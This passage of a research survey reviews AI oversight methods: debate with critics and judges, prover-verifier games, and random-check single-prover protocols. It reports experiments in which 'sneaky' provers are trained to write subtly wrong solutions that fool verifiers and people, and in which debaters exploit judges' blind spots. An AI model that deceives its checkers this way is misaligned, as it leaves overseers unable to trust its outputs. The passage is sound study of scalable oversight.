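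Arcadia counts the second critique as a successful counterexample. The program is wrong, but so is the precise number that persuaded the judge. The right answer is 5, because the walker takes one move to reach the first point, one to return, and on average three more to reach the other. If a critic had made the same kind of mistake about a correct program, the judge might have rejected that program too. An experiment that records only whether the verdict was right would count this as a correct refutation and might overestimate how well the judge can tell real objections from invented ones.

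### Whether the critic has to be trained as well

Debate training normally improves the critic along with the solver, but Arcadia's experiments suggest that improving the critic may be unnecessary. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker model scored the results. The researchers imitated optimization pressure by picking the highest-scoring of several solutions, and they could vary the pressure on each side separately.

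The main experiments used 28 questions, divided among programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions that an unaided judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of an ordinary one, made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks. Adding a rebuttal helped with the programs and puzzles but made the selected proofs less accurate.

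The researchers gave solvers without a critic as much extra thinking as a whole debate uses, to check whether the extra text alone was responsible. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

Averages may hide a benefit from stronger critics. On five of the ten programming questions, selecting better critiques helped because these were more likely to include a worked counterexample. On another question, even the best critics could not produce one, and selecting the most damaging critiques made the chosen solutions less accurate. The three-rate model predicts this, since pressure on a critic who can't find the flaw mostly produces more convincing made-up criticisms. Arcadia Alignment calls its overall result on optimizing the critic inconclusive, partly because the estimates get noisier as selection gets stricter.

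Kenton and colleagues report preliminary runs that point the other way. Solvers trained against a fixed critic did about as well as solvers with no critic, or worse. The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from a model's ordinary answers to one question can't produce a trick that the model would almost never use, while training can build one up over thousands of questions. A fixed critic may therefore cope with selection but fail to keep up with training.

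In a follow-up, Arcadia found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved the choice of solutions a lot, while looking for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Part of what debate appears to achieve may therefore come from having an inconsistent judge evaluate each solution several times.

### Fixed judges and retrained judges

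A 2026 version of the image game raises the same possibility. The researchers divided each image into 36 squares and showed the judge only four. A consultant named what the image showed and chose all four squares. In the debates considered here, a critic chose two of them to make the judge doubt the first player's answer. The researchers varied the optimization pressure by changing how many of its best options each player chose from at random. With many options, the choice was close to chance, and with only one, it was the best possible move.

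The table shows how often the first player correctly named the image's class. The clothing images had been altered so that simple statistical patterns no longer revealed the class.

| Judge and players | Handwritten digits | Altered clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed judge, random squares, opinions averaged | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Fixed judge, fully optimized consultant | 90.4% | 50.6% |
| Fixed judge, fully optimized debaters | 95.3% | 73.3% |
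| Retrained judge, consultant | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Retrained judge, debaters | 93.4% | 75.4% |

With the fixed judge, optimization pressure made the consultant less truthful on all six sets of images, by 3 to 23 percentage points. The consultant found unusual combinations of squares that fooled the classifier. When a critic chose half the squares, the first player stayed about as truthful under full pressure as under none. This resembles the result for the mathematics solvers, where extra pressure did harm mainly when nobody replied.

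However, debate did at most about 3 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random squares, which involves no strategy. Once the researchers trained the judge on the games it was actually judging, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. The researchers conclude that the critic had mostly been keeping the first player away from the judge's blind spots. If those blind spots can be removed another way, a critic is less useful.

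Several features of the experiment limit how much this result counts against debate. Retraining the judge required the true label of every image, and developers would have no such labels for the questions that need debate. In the retrained games, the players searched only a sample of the possible moves, so they were under somewhat less optimization pressure than the strongest players in the fixed-judge games. The images also suited averaging unusually well, because four random squares often give an accurate impression of a digit, while four random sentences from a book would seldom answer a question about its plot. Finally, the players could only reveal squares, so they could not explain a chain of reasoning or direct the judge to one step of it, which is where, according to the theory of debate, an opponent should help most.

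A stronger critic also made the first player's answer slightly more truthful but the revealed squares harder to interpret, so the judge's own guesses became less accurate. As in the mathematics experiments, a critic that improved the answers did not necessarily improve the verdicts.

### Conditions that none of the experiments created

All of these experiments used tasks with an answer key so that researchers could measure accuracy. In mathematics and programming, the judge can also check claims by calculation. Calculation can't settle whether a research plan is wise or a summary is fair, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones for such questions. A short limit on critiques might also do more harm there, since a fair objection to a research plan may need more than one sentence.

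The language-model judges were also close to the debaters in ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved two thirds of the problems alone, while the debate-trained solver peaked at about three quarters, so the judge could often check a solution by working out the answer itself. Even the weakened judge had the same underlying knowledge. A person supervising a system with far greater abilities would have to rely much more on what the debaters said. The image games had a bigger gap between players and judge, but the players couldn't misdescribe the squares they revealed.

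These experiments also gave a solver little opportunity to hide an error in an obfuscated argument. The mathematics solver had to write out its whole solution, which was short enough for the critic to read in full. The one attempt to train debaters on arguments they leave mostly unwritten, which used the prover-estimator protocol, barely changed how its models played. A word limit or a rebuttal wouldn't help a critic who can't tell where the mistake in such an argument is.

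## Prover-verifier games: one prover and a trained checker

In the 2026 image game, retraining the judge on the games it was judging protected it about as well as adding a critic did. Prover-verifier games apply the same idea to claims in general. The developer trains the verifier in advance on misleading solutions.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. A powerful prover studies the problem and sends a message to a weaker verifier, which then estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's reward depends on being right, while the prover's depends on the verifier saying yes, whatever the truth. They therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

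The ideal verifier can always be convinced of a true "yes" and never of a false one. Whether the game produces one depends on who chooses a strategy first, where a strategy is a general rule for handling every problem. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders, which fall into four groups.

| Order of moves | What happens at equilibrium |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, before seeing the problem | The verifier checks reliably |
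| Both choose at once, before seeing the problem | The verifier may check reliably, or may ignore the prover |
| The prover chooses first, then the verifier, and then they see the problem | The prover's messages reveal nothing |
| The verifier chooses after seeing the problem | The verifier simply states the answer and learns no way of checking |

Suppose the prover chooses first, the right answer is yes half the time, and the verifier cannot solve the problems alone. The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages reveal nothing, the verifier always gives yes a 50% probability, and the penalty is 0.69. If the messages move that probability to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half, the average penalty rises to 1.20, because the drop to 10% raises the penalty by far more than the rise to 90% lowers it. The prover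 therefore does best by pooling, which means sending the same uninformative messages whether the answer is yes or no.

A verifier that chooses its rule first must assume the prover will send whatever that rule accepts. If a false claim could satisfy the rule, the verifier would lose accuracy, so its best choice is a rule that only true claims can satisfy, if one exists. Similarly, an employer who announces a schooling requirement before anyone enrols sets it at a level that only the better type of worker will choose to meet.

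Anil and colleagues tested the game on small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The prover always claimed that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, and the prover sent it a message indicating where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and optimized the prover against it. The verifier rejected every false claim, and it rejected 99% when the researchers optimized the messages directly. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none.

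They ran this test because a verifier can reach high accuracy during training by learning a "tell", a habit that gives away the prover's false messages but is unrelated to the truth. The result is encouraging but narrow, because a blue plus is hard evidence that the prover can point to but cannot create.

### Grade-school mathematics at OpenAI

Three years later, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tried a version of the game with language models. The aim was to produce legible solutions, meaning ones that are easy for a reader to check. The models came from the GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school word problems, which are far easier than the competition mathematics in the debate training of 2026. In the main run, the verifier's original training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

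Each round had three steps:

1. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the prover by reinforcement learning, telling it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover earned rewards for right solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong ones.
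3. They stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, and added the new solutions to the verifier's examples.

Both models started each round from the same original state, so the number of steps the sneaky prover needed is a rough measure of how much training it takes to produce a convincing falsehood. That number rose over the rounds. Because the two provers were one model with different instructions, Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against each round's verifier. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attacker beat it within 8,000 steps in any round after the first. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

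The verifier stood in for human judges, so the researchers also hired contractors to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized solutions.

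Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, which the researchers balanced between right and wrong. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the helpful prover now solved many more problems. What the prover learned from a small model carried over to people, even without training on human ratings.

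The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution. They judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the fall, and practice could have made it look smaller. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

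The sneaky solutions became subtler on the whole. When GPT-4 rated them piece by piece, the worst piece stayed bad but the average piece improved. One solution from round 3 calculates how much paint is needed for 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400, gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. But another solution from the same round makes the obvious error of counting 11 days in November, and the verifier scored that one highly too.

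The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model, so a developer who keeps the helpful one for its clear explanations also keeps the sneaky one. If the pilot's result holds, that model has learned to write wrong solutions that people find harder to catch.

### What legibility costs in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for right answers. OpenAI reported that the helpful prover achieved half of the possible gain in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the other prover. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a legibility tax. This tax would correspond to the better workers' schooling in Spence's model, because it falls on the side that is telling the truth.

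Kirchner and colleagues suspected, however, that much of this loss of accuracy was avoidable. Their prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and training another to rewrite the solution so that it can be checked.

Kim and Lee tried this with much smaller models, again on grade-school mathematics. They trained a solver only for accuracy, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions without changing the answers. A sneaky translator wrote convincing cases for wrong answers, and a verifier learned to tell the two kinds of text apart.

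| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared. But the ordinary game did much worse here than in OpenAI's experiments, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that their prover may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They also didn't run any tests with people. The 56.9% measures how well the translator preserved the solver's answers, not whether a reader could tell which 43% were wrong. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which matches the 2024 pattern, though over only two rounds.

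### Whether falsehoods keep getting more expensive

Learning to fool the verifier takes a one-time effort, as it did for the models that learned to fool reasoning judges. But retraining the verifier makes the old trick useless, so the sneaky prover has to find another, and in OpenAI's main run the next trick was harder to find.

The sneaky prover still caught up, because a round ended only when its wrong solutions scored as high as the right ones. At that point the verifier's score no longer separates right solutions from wrong ones. The next verifier can resist that exploit, but only until a prover finds another. For the larger verifiers, we know only that the attacks did not succeed within 8,000 steps, which gives a lower bound on the cost but doesn't show how fast it grows. Kirchner and colleagues' plots of both provers' scores against training steps show that both kinds of solution became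 steadily more convincing within each round. Where the wrong ones caught up, they had gained more per step than the right ones. This doesn't quite test single crossing, which compares the cost of a further gain from the same score, because the wrong solutions started lower.

False claims also don't always become harder to defend. A verifier as large as the prover became no more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and the provers wrote gibberish.

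The choice of reward also mattered. One alternative put more weight on whether the prover gave a correct or incorrect solution, as its role required, than on how convincing the solution was. Under this reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the mathematics. Anil and colleagues had worried about this kind of cue. It can separate true from false very well in training, but a liar who learns the honest style can copy it with almost no effort.

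All of this training relied on an answer key, both to teach the verifier and to reward the two provers. If a key exists, a developer can already reward right answers directly, so the game's main value there is legibility. On questions without a key, the obvious use for a trained verifier is to supply the reward. One of the attacks imitated this by training a prover on the verifier's score alone, and the attack counted as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. This attack and one other kept beating the smaller verifier until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers would also work on subjects without them, but they used only one dataset and could not test this.

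The solutions were also short, and each ended in one number. A game with a single message resembles the short, quickly checked proofs of the class NP. Barnes and Christiano reached a limit close to this for debaters with realistic computing power, so in theory removing the opponent may lose little. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalized the game to several kinds of interaction between provers and verifiers, and tested it on a toy graph problem and on checking code. None of these experiments tested whether a verifier could learn to reject an obfuscated argument, which needs far more steps than a grade-school solution.

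### A single prover and random checks

The guarantees in these training games are empirical, meaning that a trained verifier has withstood the attacks people have tried. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked instead for a proof that a single prover cannot fool the verifier, at least for some kinds of question.

Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid debate because it assumes that both AI systems have a reason to argue properly, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption especially doubtful, since it depends on debate's central claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

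Computations that consult a black box, such as human judgment or the web, are the obstacle for a single prover. A 2025 theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out a single-prover method that works for every such computation. If the conclusion depends on each of many unrelated human judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues therefore consider only ε-robust computations, whose results stay the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the black box's answers are changed. They argue that this requirement is natural when the answers come from people, who make mistakes, and that rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote can often make a computation robust.

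In the simplest protocol, the prover runs the whole computation and records every question it asks the black box and every answer it gets. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, which prevents it from changing an entry later, much as cross-examination prevents a debater from changing what a statement meant. The prover then uses a standard cryptographic technique to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to the black box, and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

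Suppose 100 of 300 drug studies are favourable and the prover claims that most are. It has to misreport at least 51 studies. The computation tolerates 50 wrong answers, so ε is 1/6 and the verifier checks 12 studies. The chance that it misses every false entry is about 11%, and repeating the procedure lowers that chance. If 147 studies were favourable, the prover would have to misreport only four, and the verifier would need 200 checks. The theorem requires the same robustness for every question the computation might be given, so a simple majority would qualify only if somebody could rule out close votes.

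For a robust computation, this comes close to satisfying single crossing. An honest prover needs to do only a feasible amount of work, while a dishonest one gains almost nothing from extra effort unless it can break the cryptography. Another version of the protocol doesn't rely on cryptography and holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work. That version also needs more checks when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones.

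Chen and colleagues cover one other case, in which the black box follows a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic formula. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so the verifier needs only one query to compare the prover's record with the black box at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial. It is harder to see how this could apply to human judgment, because the random point usually won't correspond to a question anyone could ask a person.

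### Who pays for finding the flaw

In doubly-efficient debate, the critic has to redo the work to find the faulty step. In a prover-verifier game, the developer uses the answer key and a sneaky prover to find the verifier's weaknesses in advance. Chen and colleagues' protocol requires no search. The verifier makes random checks, which work because a false conclusion needs many false entries.

The opponent in debate is therefore most valuable for fragile arguments. The obfuscated argument with 4,096 steps tolerates no errors, so the formula gives more than 8,000 random checks, and the verifier might as well go through every step. A critic who knew where the mistake was would save nearly all that work, but in an obfuscated argument the critic doesn't know. If the conclusion could still hold with errors in a tenth of the steps, 20 random checks would be enough and the critic would add little.

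Random checks can also expose a mistaken belief that the prover would share with a critic copied from it. A verifier that asks people about random steps will find the mistake if the belief is about what people would say and affects enough steps.

The weak point is the human check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people may misjudge even a prescribed check. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the black box is always right and consistent. If people instead gave an unexpected answer 1% of the time, a completely honest record with 200 checks would pass only 13% of the time, because one mismatch is enough for rejection. In the three-rate model, this is a false-alarm rate of 87%. A designer could presumably allow a few mismatches and make more checks, and doubly-efficient debate already has a version for judgments that vary. Neither would help if people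 were wrong in the same direction every time.

Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation to be done, even though it is too weak to run that computation itself. A company can describe how to review 300 drug studies, but it usually cannot write down the procedure for judging whether a research plan is wise. Chen and colleagues leave tasks like the second to future work.
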